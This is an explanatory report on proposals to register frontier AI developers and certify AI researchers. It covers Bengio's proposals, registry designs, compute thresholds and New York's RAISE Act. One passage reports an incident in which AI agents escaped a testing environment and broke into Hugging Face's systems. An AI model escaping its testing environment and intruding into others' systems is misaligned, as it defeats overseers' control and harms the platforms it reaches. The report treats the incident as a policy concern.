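# Registering Companies That Build Advanced AI and Requiring Ethics Training for AI Researchers

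## What is being proposed, and who proposed it?

Registering AI companies and training AI researchers in ethics are two proposals for giving the public more control over the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Registration would require a company that builds powerful AI to tell a government who it is and what it is building. The training proposal would require or encourage the people who build these systems to study the consequences of their work, and a recognized body might certify that they had done so. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, proposed both in a BBC interview in May 2023. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems.

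According to *‘I feel lost’* (Reynolds, 2023), Bengio said that companies building powerful AI products should register. He said governments have to track what these companies are doing and "need to be able to audit them", which he called the minimum for any other sector, such as aeroplanes, cars or pharmaceuticals. He also said that people "close to these systems" should have "a kind of certification" and that they need ethical training, which computer scientists do not usually get. The proposal takes up only a few sentences, and the published quotations do not specify what a company would file, who would certify a researcher, or whether someone without a certificate could keep working.

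Small changes of wording in the coverage made the proposal look bigger than it was. Reynolds opens by saying that Bengio wants all companies that build AI products to be registered, but later adds the word "powerful", which limits the proposal to a fraction of them. Information Age's *AI development needs state control, says pioneer* does not support its own headline, since it describes registration, audits and ethical training like that of doctors. *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*, in the newsletter The Batch, turned his "we need" into a proposal to require training and certification of computer scientists. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio denied ever saying that he felt lost over his life's work, as the BBC's headline claimed, but he did not dispute the passages on registration and training.

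### Telling a government, or asking it

Five terms recur in this debate, and people often confuse them. The table lists them in order, from duties to disclose information to duties to obtain permission. Certification comes last because it concerns a person's competence and can fall anywhere on that scale.

| Term | Meaning | Can an authority refuse? | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A duty to give information to the public | No | The ingredients on a food label |
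| Registration | A duty to file specified information with a government, which records it and does not judge whether the activity is safe | No, if the filing is complete and truthful | Setting up a company: the registrar enters its name, address and directors |
| Licensing | A rule that an activity may begin only after an authority has found that the applicant meets set criteria; the authority can withdraw its permission | Yes | A doctor's license to practice |
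| Approval regulation | Licensing applied to one product at a time | Yes, for each product | A new medicine |
| Certification | A statement by a recognized body that a person has met a standard | The body can withhold its certificate; the law decides whether the person may work without one | A US doctor's specialty certificate, which comes on top of the license |

The third column matters most. A registrar will enter a company even if its business plan seems bad, because judging the plan isn't the registrar's job. A government may still fine a company that fails to file or that files false information, but a registrar, unlike a licensing authority, can't stop a project it dislikes.

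On this scale, Bengio's proposal in the interview ranks slightly above bare registration, because he also wanted governments to have the power to audit companies' practices from outside. The industries he compared AI with rank much higher. Aviation regulators approve each new aircraft design before it carries passengers, and drug makers need approval for each medicine. The European Union also approves each type of car before sale, though in the United States manufacturers certify their own. In May 2023 Bengio was asking for only the lightest regulation these industries face, not the approval regulation his comparison might suggest.

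### Companies, models and people

A law also needs a test for "powerful", and the usual one is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and US laws and bills usually define them as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need about three years to do that many, so AI companies run thousands of chips at once to train models faster. A frontier developer is a company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. Some rules apply only to "large" frontier developers, which also meet a revenue or spending test.

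Compute is a rough proxy for danger. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, prepared for a US Senate forum in December 2023, Bengio (2023) still supported using it because nobody can be sure what an advanced system will be able to do before it exists, but regulators can ask about the scale of its training in advance. He accepted that the threshold would have to change as AI technology grew more efficient.

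An AI register could cover companies, models or training runs, or individual engineers. Aviation has separate licenses for airlines and pilots, and a registration for each aircraft. A list of AI companies would show who is in the business, but not that one of them had just started training a far larger model. For that, a government needs a list of models or training runs. Neither list would show whether engineers are fit for the work, and neither would provide a record that stays with them when they leave for a competitor.

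Bengio drew these distinctions himself two months after the BBC interview, in testimony submitted to a US Senate subcommittee in July. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, asked for registration of AI systems trained with more than a specified amount of compute, licenses "for companies and people with access to highly capable systems", and ethics review boards in academic and industrial labs whose work could bring rapid advances in AI. He pointed out that very few people may fly passenger jets, and that they are selected for "trustworthiness, skills and ethical integrity". Others have since discussed licensing individuals at length, including Sharma (2025), in *AI’s Hippocratic Oath*, who would require engineers to hold a license before they build commercial AI products.

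In response to the July hearing, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, asked Congress to require that large groups of computing hardware be registered, so that regulators could follow AI development through the machines it depends on.

### What Bengio has asked for since

The July testimony shows that Bengio came to support registration and licensing within weeks of each other, rather than moving slowly from the first to the second. Only the emphasis has changed since then.

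Registration is still prominent in the December 2023 statement, which says advanced AI "must instead be registered and monitored". Here "instead" means instead of being released as open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run or alter them. Bengio argued that once copies sit on countless machines, nobody can report to a government where they all are. He welcomed President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which made developers report on their largest training runs (President Trump revoked it in January 2025), but noted that "it does not impose controls". His main recommendation, which is approval regulation in the terms above, went much further. Regulators should treat a potentially dangerous system as unsafe until its developer has proved otherwise, as they do with a new drug, and should authorize it only on scientific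 evidence.

By late 2025 he was also promoting compulsory liability insurance for AI developers. In a social media post, he called it "an option worth considering" (Bengio, 2025). On September 23, 2026, he addressed the UN Security Council as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI. *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the meeting, which France convened, as the Council's first devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to the published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that "Frontier AI should be licensed like other critical technologies", and named medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and, separately, safe to deploy. They would also have to report all security incidents and carry liability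 insurance, which he no longer presented as only an option.

Stanciuc's first sentence misreports Bengio as asking for licenses for frontier AI "in areas like medicine, aviation, and nuclear energy". That would be a rule about where people use AI, but Bengio had named those fields as precedents for a rule about building it.

A few weeks later, Bengio and Hinton joined some 400 scientists in an open letter calling for an international regulator and public disclosure of AI breaches, as Nichols reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026). Disclosure is a separate request from licensing and a much less demanding one.

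Ethics training does not appear in the Security Council speech or the December 2023 statement. Bengio's closest formal proposals, from July 2023, are ethics review boards and licenses for people. Since his May 2023 interview, he has developed his ideas about companies into a fairly full regulatory scheme but has added little on training.

### Who else asked, and in what words

Bengio was neither the first nor the only prominent figure to raise registration or licensing. The main early calls were these:

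- In May 2023 Sam Altman, in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), proposed, as chief executive of OpenAI, "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities.
- In July 2023 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told senators that effective regulation presupposes "licensing of providers and registration of regulated objects", in testimony reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023).
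- In October 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, called for mandatory registration of models above a capability threshold, open-source copies included.
- In March 2024 the same group, meeting in Beijing, asked governments to register large training runs as well as models.
- In May 2024 Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, in the *Science* paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, asked for registration of key information about frontier systems and said that governments must be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future ones.
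- In September 2024 the Dialogues' Venice statement proposed an international body that would see to it that states adopt basic measures, model registration among them.

The proposals all include registration. Where licensing appears, it usually applies to something else, such as the provider in Russell's version or future systems in the *Science* paper. News coverage tends to miss this distinction. VICE's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’* kept only the licensing half of Altman's "licensing or registration", although Altman also told the senators he wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licenses. Coverage of the Venice statement could leave out registration altogether. The line that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) quoted from the scientists' letter was about catastrophic risks that "could arrive at any time".

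When Altman next testified before Congress, in May 2025, his tone had changed. According to Fortune (2025), he stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow down American AI. His remarks were not a formal withdrawal of the 2023 proposal, but they make the date important when citing him as a supporter of licensing.

Russell made the most practical case. He observed that restaurants in the United States need around ten permits to open, plus government-mandated training for every employee, and that some 50,000 new ones open every year anyway. The comparison shows that paperwork need not stifle an industry, but it is a weaker argument for licensing AI, because a health inspector knows what a safe kitchen looks like. Russell conceded in the same testimony that nobody yet knew how to write a safety criterion that would prohibit only those systems that pose an existential risk. In the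 meantime, he proposed basic requirements, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves or break into other computers. Unlike a license, a register doesn't depend on safety criteria, which helps to explain why so many of these proposals include one.

### The worry behind both proposals

A few companies build the most capable systems, and much of the possible damage would fall on people who had no part in the decision to build them. West (2026), testifying to the US Senate's banking committee in June, accused the firms of taking risks that "the wider economy and the public" also bear. Bengio made a similar political argument at the Security Council, saying that a small group in a handful of countries was deciding for everyone.

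Outsiders also struggle to judge how large the risk is. In his 2023 testimony, Altman told senators that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, refused more than 99 percent of requests for disallowed content, and that the company had spent more than six months testing and improving it before release. The senators had no government records to check these claims against. That December, Bengio wrote that regulators had "little to no visibility" into chips, data centers and frontier models, a problem that registration is meant to address. He added that governments should know where these models are, as they do with uranium.

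Training is aimed at the people inside the companies, who can see what outsiders cannot. Bengio's July 2023 testimony listed "insufficient understanding of consequences" and negligence among the ways people cause harm through AI, and he could have cited himself as an example. He wrote that August that for most of his research career, which began in 1986, he had not considered that his results might serve harmful ends as well as good ones. But his account also gives reason to doubt how much a course would achieve. He had read Russell's book on the dangers of advanced AI before its publication in 2019 and understood the argument, yet he carried on with his research as before until ChatGPT changed his mind.

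## How would a register of AI developers work?

Two proposals with overlapping authors describe most fully what a company would file and when. The first, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), appeared in July 2023, two months after the BBC interview. Under this scheme, the developer of a large generative model would confidentially tell a government the model's size, how it was trained and on what data, and its known capabilities. The developer would not hand over the model itself or the data files. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal.

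McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) worked the idea out in detail a year later in *AI Model Registries*. Hadfield is one of the four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on the paper, so it is not independent support for the earlier sketch. Hadfield had also been advising OpenAI on policy since 2018. Under the proposal, a government would collect only information it has a stated use for, most of which developers already have, and would attach no safety standard or licensing condition to registration. *AI Model Registries* argues that licensing suits mature industries, where regulators know which precautions work, and that AI safety testing had not reached that point. Running a register would teach officials about the technology, and a legislature could build a licensing scheme on it later.

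### What goes on the register, and when

Both designs register models, so the rules must define what counts as one model. GPT-3, the OpenAI system behind the first ChatGPT, began as a family of eight models, the largest about a thousand times the size of the smallest. By 2024, at least fifty models could be called GPT-3. Requiring a full filing for each would create too much paperwork for the company and the registrar. US drug regulators have the same problem with medicines that differ only in dose, and they accept a single registration covering every dose.

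McKernon and colleagues borrow that solution. A developer would register a family of models and describe only its most capable members. A new version would need a full filing if it exceeded the family's previous best by, say, 20 percent in size, training compute, amount of training data, or score on a test of some dangerous ability. For smaller updates, the developer would report only a name. Any version released more than two years after the first registration would start a new family, because a model from 2030 could far outperform one from 2027 with the same size and training compute.

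Companies would be tempted to put everything they make into one family. To discourage that, the proposal would hold every member of a family to the strictest duty that applies to any of them, so a developer that grouped a toy model with its flagship would have to guard both equally well. This would probably work, but it's a complicated rule for a register that is supposed to be minimal.

If a company registers a model before training it, the government has months to prepare, but the company can't yet say what the model will be able to do, and many models are never released. Other industries tend to register early. US drug companies do so before clinical trials, and pesticide makers before manufacture. McKernon and colleagues nevertheless chose registration just before public release, because outsiders then start using and attacking the model. They conceded that a model could do harm earlier,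 if it escaped control during testing or somebody stole it, and left earlier registration as a long-term goal.

That concession matters more now than in 2024 because, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment in July 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. A register of released models might have contained nothing about the system responsible. Lawmakers have chosen to require registration at an earlier stage. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027, and its registration section, New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars large developers from even developing a frontier model in the state without a current filing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER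 Act* (2026), a federal bill introduced in July, contains the same rule. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

Entries also go out of date, so McKernon and colleagues would have developers confirm or correct theirs twice a year. They thought the quarterly reports that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 would keep companies under constant pressure and reveal little more than twice-yearly updates. They also thought yearly updates would be too slow for AI. The renewal interval is two years in New York and one year under the FRONTIER Act, with earlier renewal after a material change. Those intervals are long for AI, but the filings contain mostly names and addresses, which change slowly.

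### What the developer files, and who may read it

The longer design lists eleven items: basic facts about the company; whether the model is open; its size in parameters; the compute used to train it; the amount, type and origin of the training data; an outline of the architecture; the hardware; the security measures; the company's own test results; a few plain sentences on the model's purposes; and how the company monitors the model after release.

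Most of these details have a specific use. A named legal entity with an address gives a regulator or a court somebody to hold responsible. Whether a model is openly released matters because a company can't recall a faulty model that strangers have already downloaded. A model's size, compute and data help officials forecast what the next generation of models will be able to do. The paper treats revenue, ownership, insurance and major clients as optional. New York and the FRONTIER Act take nearly the opposite approach. Their registration clauses cover the company's names, offices, contacts and principal owners, but not its models. Other duties in the same texts cover the models.

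Hadfield and colleagues wanted the filings kept confidential to protect trade secrets, and contrasted this with the public database in the EU's draft AI Act. McKernon and colleagues add safety reasons. Saboteurs could use the location of a data center, and test results could help people misuse a model's dangerous abilities. Rivals might also race to overtake a model if they could read how large it is and how its developer trained it. The public could only use a search page to check whether a given model is registered.

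The same authors add that a private register is easier to set up because it attracts less public scrutiny and less resistance from AI companies. That is probably true, but anyone who worries about regulators growing too close to the companies they oversee would see the reduced scrutiny as a drawback. The public also learns nothing about which companies are building the most capable systems beyond what it can find by searching for names.

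A published list of registered companies is a reasonable middle course, and both New York and the FRONTIER Act include one. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the federal bill, welcomes the chance to finally see who works at this scale. It mentions SSI, an AI company valued at $32 billion whose website ran to about 320 words. But SSI might not be on the list, because the bill requires only companies with revenue above $50 million over three years to register, however much they spend.

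### Who checks the filings?

Someone has to check whether companies' filings are accurate. McKernon and colleagues want government employees to run the register, with little outsourcing. They point to the private credit ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, and to the arrangement that let Boeing certify parts of its own aircraft for the US aviation regulator. Investigators found shortcomings in that arrangement after crashes. Running the register in-house would also give governments the technical staff they lack.

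Their design is weaker on verification. Officials would receive the developer's own test results and account of its security, and the proposal includes no inspectors. The proposal cites the US register of organizations that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins as a precedent, but there the government inspects laboratories and runs background checks on key people. Without the audit power Bengio wanted, a registrar would have trouble detecting a false entry unless an employee spoke up or something went wrong. The newer proposals try to address this with outside examiners. For example, New York's RAISE Act 2.0, a bill from October 2026, would have the state license them.

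### What happens to a company that doesn't file?

McKernon and colleagues favor fines set as a share of turnover, because a fixed sum that would ruin a university team would not deter a large company. The EU's data protection law works this way, with fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover. They also cite the $2.3 billion that Pfizer paid in 2009 for promoting drugs for unapproved uses, about 4.6 percent of its turnover that year.

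New York set a fixed penalty of $1,000 a day. A company with $500 million in revenue, about the smallest that must file, would owe $365,000 for not filing for a year, which is less than a tenth of one percent of its revenue. A penalty of 4 percent of revenue would be $20 million. The FRONTIER Act's registration clause sets a penalty of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. These sums would not worry a company that spends billions on computing, but operating without a filing would also be unlawful, and the US attorney general could ask a court to enforce the federal duty.

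In both designs, however, the main sanction is the ban on using unregistered models. Suppose a phone maker wants to build a chatbot into its next handset. The phone maker could be fined if the model behind the chatbot should be on the register and isn't. Before signing a contract, its lawyers would therefore look up the model's identifier on the public search page and ask the developer to guarantee in writing that the registration is valid. A developer that had not registered its model would lose this sale, and others like it, to competitors that had registered theirs. The legal departments of large companies would do much of the searching for unregistered models at their own expense, so the government would not have to hunt for them.

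The law already uses customers and suppliers in this way. Banks must verify their clients' identities, and American pharmacies must check that a licensed practitioner wrote the prescription before dispensing a controlled drug. McKernon and colleagues would give businesses six to twelve months to learn the rules and scale fines to the size of the user. They see little point in prosecuting members of the public who chat with an unregistered model.

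The mechanism works only if the developer needs law-abiding customers. A company that runs its strongest model only for its own research has no customers who could refuse to buy it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model from a foreign website signs no contract and gets no guarantee. Hadfield and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that most developers would comply, so a refusal to register would help the police identify who is worth investigating, but this helps only if the authorities already know that the unregistered model exists.

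The ban on using unregistered models also gives the registrar a power that registration alone would not. Hadfield and colleagues propose removal from the register as the minimum penalty for a deceptive filing, which would immediately shut the model out of the legal market. A licensing authority can do much the same by withdrawing permission. The register would itself become a licensing scheme if the law let officials remove a model because they thought it dangerous, rather than only because its entry was missing, incomplete or false.

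### Which models are big enough?

A register of every AI model would be useless, so the law needs a test for who must file. Ideally, the test would measure what a model can do. Hadfield and colleagues wanted a threshold that combined size with capabilities, set slightly above those of GPT-4, then the most capable public model. McKernon and colleagues judged the available capability tests too unreliable to decide who must file. In another Carnegie paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if discovering one brings it under regulation.

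McKernon and colleagues therefore use measurable stand-ins. They suggest that a developer should register a model that meets any of these conditions:

- training with at least 10^26 operations
- training on at least 10^14 tokens, the words and fragments of words into which developers divide text
- at least 10^12 parameters active while the model runs
- training with at least 10^23 operations, if the model learned mainly from data on a high-risk field or has proved able to make dangerous work in that field easier. The fields are nuclear, chemical and biological technology, cyberattacks, and AI that copies or improves itself.

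The last condition is meant to cover small specialist models, such as one trained on genetic sequences, but it could also cover many ordinary ones. Training GPT-3 already took about 3 × 10^23 operations in 2020, and many general-purpose models can now help a beginner with hacking. If read broadly, the condition would fill the register with the low-risk models that the proposal was meant to exclude.

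Developers can estimate training compute before they begin. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. This gives a common rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The table applies it to three models, each trained on 20 trillion tokens. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act set their thresholds at 10^26 operations.

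| Parameters | Estimated compute | Above the EU line (10^25)? | Above the US line (10^26)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 2.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 trillion, of which 100 billion are active for each token | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

The third model has a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The formula counts only the parameters that are active for each token, so one model advertised as having a trillion parameters can be above the American threshold while another is below it.

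### Why training compute is becoming a weaker test

Compute was a sensible measure while companies improved models mainly by training larger ones on more data. Ball and Ramakrishnan say this changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. In mathematics and programming, o1 outperformed much larger efforts. A far smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models in the same subjects and almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

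Reinforcement learning comes after the main training run. When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, the main run used roughly 99 percent of training compute. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan report, later training took perhaps 10 to 20 percent, and many observers expected that share to grow. New York and the FRONTIER Act count later training toward their threshold. A main run of 9 × 10^25 operations is below it, but if later training makes up a fifth of the total, the model reaches about 1.1 × 10^26 and is covered. Counting these operations doesn't solve the larger problem that an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add much more capability than one spent on the main run.

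Measures of training also leave out the computing power that a model uses while it works on a question. Models like o1 give better answers when they have more time to work. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in an October 2024 lecture that the effect was equivalent to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. Even if the true gain were a small fraction of that, a model below the threshold would be able to compete with models far above it. Users can also run hundreds of small models side by side on parts of one task. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a group is safer than one large model just because each small model was cheap to train.

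Distillation creates another gap in thresholds based on computing power. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, giving it much of the large model's skill at a fraction of the cost. By the formula above, training a small model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes only 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of the EU threshold. In defining a frontier model, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) counts the original training run and any later changes to that model. On a plain reading, the operations used to train the large model do not count toward the small one. Ball and Ramakrishnan list similar questions, such as whether to count the computing power used to generate artificial training data, to repeat a failed run, or to discover a new design with the help of an older AI model. Two states could answer these questions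 differently, so the same model could be covered in one state but not the other.

A fixed training-compute threshold also becomes too broad over time, because more and more unremarkable models will exceed it as chips become cheaper. For this reason, legislators amended SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor later vetoed, to cover only models that also cost at least $100 million to train.

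Under the FRONTIER Act, the responsible official could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out. The bill's text confirms this and requires a review at least every two years. The official could raise the threshold as chips get cheaper, but if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less compute, Congress would have to pass another law to lower it.

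Ball and Ramakrishnan accept stand-ins because the law uses them all the time, and they know of no better one than compute among the properties of models. Compute is still a fair way to find the largest training runs, but falling below the threshold no longer means that a model is harmless.

### Registering the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on the company rather than the model. They argue that AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers. Once a pill has left the factory, the manufacturer can do little to make it more dangerous, so it makes sense to regulate each drug. A bank's safe product can become risky overnight if something goes wrong inside the bank, so American law sets many of its rules for the institution. AI developers also face risks that aren't properties of a model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, an employee might sabotage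 the safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent both. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for instance if a capable agent lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weak model has it.

Their approach also removes the need to define what counts as a new model, which McKernon and colleagues did with model families, a 20 percent rule and a two-year limit. A regulated company would instead report at fixed intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in all its systems, and report separately before a decision that carries serious risk. These requirements would apply whether the company called a system a new model or an update.

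A register of companies would still have a drawback for the scheme described above, because the phone maker's lawyers need to know whether a particular model is registered, and the register would show only whether its developer is. The simplest remedy would be for each registered company to list its models in its regular report. Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is compatible with this, since it mainly concerns what should bring a company under the law, not what the company must then report.

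Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that the register cover companies that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plan to spend that much in the current one. Legislators understand budgets better than training methods, and a high threshold spares small companies. Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below it, but courts and bank regulators have long experience with this tactic, and it would be easy to spot among the five to ten American firms at the frontier. A spending threshold would also miss dangerous abilities if they spread to cheap models made by many small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good solution to this problem, though they think the leading companies would need special rules even then.

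### The same company under different laws

Recent American laws and bills combine the two approaches by requiring registration only from frontier developers that also meet a financial test. That test has changed repeatedly. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the first version of New York's law covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The legislature replaced this with annual revenue above $500 million, a test that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as identical to California's. The FRONTIER Act uses both revenue and spending, while StateScoop reports that the RAISE Act 2.0 would use spending.

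A hypothetical company shows how much the choice matters. It has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and spent $2 billion on AI over three years, but it has hardly any customers and its revenue is $20 million. The table shows the result both for $20 million in total over the three years and for $20 million a year, because the difference matters.

| Rule | Financial test | $20 million in total | $20 million a year |
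|---|---|---|---|
| New York's law | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | Not covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, both over 36 months | Not covered | Covered |
| RAISE Act 2.0, as StateScoop reports it | Spending above $1 billion over three years | Covered | Covered |
| Sample test from Ball and Ramakrishnan | Spending above $1 billion last year, or planned for this year | Depends on the year | Depends on the year |

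The company is far below New York's threshold for registration, though it would still be a frontier developer with some lesser duties. The FRONTIER Act adds up revenue over 36 months, so the company must register if it earned $20 million a year, or $60 million in total, but not if it earned $20 million over the whole period. Its spending is twice the Act's threshold in either case. Under the sample test, the company is not covered if it spread the $2 billion evenly, at about $670 million a year, and doesn't plan to spend more than $1 billion this year. It is covered if it spent $1.2 billion of the total last year.

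Accountants already measure revenue, and it shows roughly how widely customers use a company's products, but it is a poor guide to how powerful an unreleased model is. The RAISE Act 2.0 would use spending instead, to reach well-funded companies that have not yet released a product. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Representative Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, defends the act's limits as a way to focus on a handful of companies and leave startups alone. The spending condition already does that, since few startups spend $1 billion. The extra revenue condition mostly exempts companies that spend heavily and sell little, which are the ones the public knows least about.

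The bill also has a higher tier for companies with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Companies in this tier face stricter outside assessment. The company in the example is far below these thresholds.

Spending tests also need careful definitions. Ball has drafted a statute that would count staff, data and contracted services for frontier research but leave out general overhead. It would combine the spending of affiliates, meaning companies where one controls the other directly or indirectly, and would treat 25 percent of the votes as control. The FRONTIER Act also combines affiliates' spending, but it defines affiliates by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a subsidiary its parent owns directly, which is the most common kind. This looks like a drafting mistake,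 and New York's law avoids it with the words "directly or indirectly". If Congress passed the bill unchanged, a company could try to stay off the register by moving part of its research into a subsidiary it owns directly.

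## Which governments already register AI developers or models?

New York is setting up the closest U.S. equivalent to the register that Bengio asked for. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and large frontier developers will need a current disclosure statement on file from January 1, 2027. China and the European Union already require filings about models and services, but New York's filings will be about the companies behind them.

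### What goes into New York's register

The rule is section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, as published by the New York State Senate. A company must list its names, offices and main owners, as well as three people for officials to contact. The first contact is responsible for receiving the state's questions about the Act.

The ownership rule is stricter for private companies. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did at any point in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners with 50 percent or more, and most large listed companies have none. An AI startup that went public could therefore leave all its investors out of its next filing.

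The company doesn't have to report to the register how many frontier models it has, how large they are or what they can do. Models are mentioned only in the renewal rule, which requires the company to renew its statement before the two years are up if ownership of a frontier model changes.

The office could probably ask for more information. Section 1428 requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and Morrison Foerster describes the office's rulemaking power as broad enough to add reporting and publication requirements. Officials might use that power to add a list of models to the form, which would bring New York's register much closer to the one McKernon and colleagues designed. A company could object that the legislature had already listed what the statement should identify, and it isn't obvious who would win.

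Registered companies also pay for the office. The state divides its costs among them "in pro rata shares", which could mean equal shares, shares based on revenue or something else. If the office cost $10 million a year and five companies split the bill equally, each would owe $2 million, more than five times the fine for a year without a filing. But a company can't avoid its share by not registering, because the office may add any unpaid share to the fine.

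The published list of companies will leave out their contact details. The Act exempts safety incident reports from the state's public records law, but that exemption doesn't mention disclosure statements. A journalist could request the ownership information, though other exemptions might apply.

### Why this is registration and not licensing

The ban on operating without a current filing resembles a license requirement, except that section 1428 gives the office no ground for refusing a filing. The section contains no test of safety, competence or financial health, and no procedure for suspending a company whose models worry officials. A company meets the condition by submitting a complete and truthful statement and paying its share.

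The Act's main safety duty requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it secures unreleased models and how it decides whether to release one. The state neither sets the level of risk a framework may allow nor approves the document. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that a new research center at SUNY Binghamton, a state university, will help officials review the frameworks, with $55 million in donations and capital funding. Those reviews could embarrass a company with a weak framework, but under the current law they couldn't stop it from operating.

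### The office and its portal

The register belongs to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks and insurers. On September 21, 2026, Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. After the announcement, the office had a little over three months to prepare for the law and about seven weeks to prepare for its first filings.

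DIGIT opened its online portal on November 10. Large frontier developers have until January 1 to register, according to the governor's announcement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Bot Mutiny notes that neither the law nor the announcement names any company that must register. Chip Dispatch mentions OpenAI and Anthropic, which is probably right given the $500 million revenue threshold, but there will be no official list until DIGIT publishes one. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

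### A thousand dollars a day, or a million?

Section 1428 of the Act sets the fine for not filing at $1,000 a day. Chip Dispatch reports that companies must register or face fines of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat offenses, but those fines are in a different section of the Act.

The larger one comes from section 1427, published as New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026). It lets the attorney general sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The section covers four kinds of misconduct:

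- failing to publish or transmit a document that the Act requires the company to publish or transmit
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about the company's own safety framework
- failing to report a safety incident
- breaking its own safety framework.

Failing to register isn't on the list by name. Section 1428 sets the penalty for that, which DIGIT imposes after notice and a hearing, without having to sue. Morrison Foerster also treats the two penalties as separate.

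The attorney general might still argue that a disclosure statement is a document the company must "transmit". The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes this argument harder to make, because it uses "transmit" for the risk summaries that companies send to the office and "filed" for the disclosure statement. Courts often assume that legislators who chose different words meant different things, and that a specific penalty takes priority over a general one. But the fines in section 1428 come on top of "any other penalty or liability" under the Act, and a company that submits a form through a website has transmitted it in the ordinary sense. A company that only fails to register probably owes $1,000 a day, but the larger fine is possible. The state has not settled the matter, and a spokesperson declined to tell reporters what enforcement against unregistered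 companies would involve.

A company with $500 million in annual revenue that stayed off the register for a full year would owe $365,000 in daily fines, which is what it takes in during about six and a half hours. The daily fines would take 1,000 days to reach the $1 million in the headlines. If the attorney general also won the maximum penalty for a first violation, the first year would cost the company $1.365 million, or 0.27 percent of its revenue.

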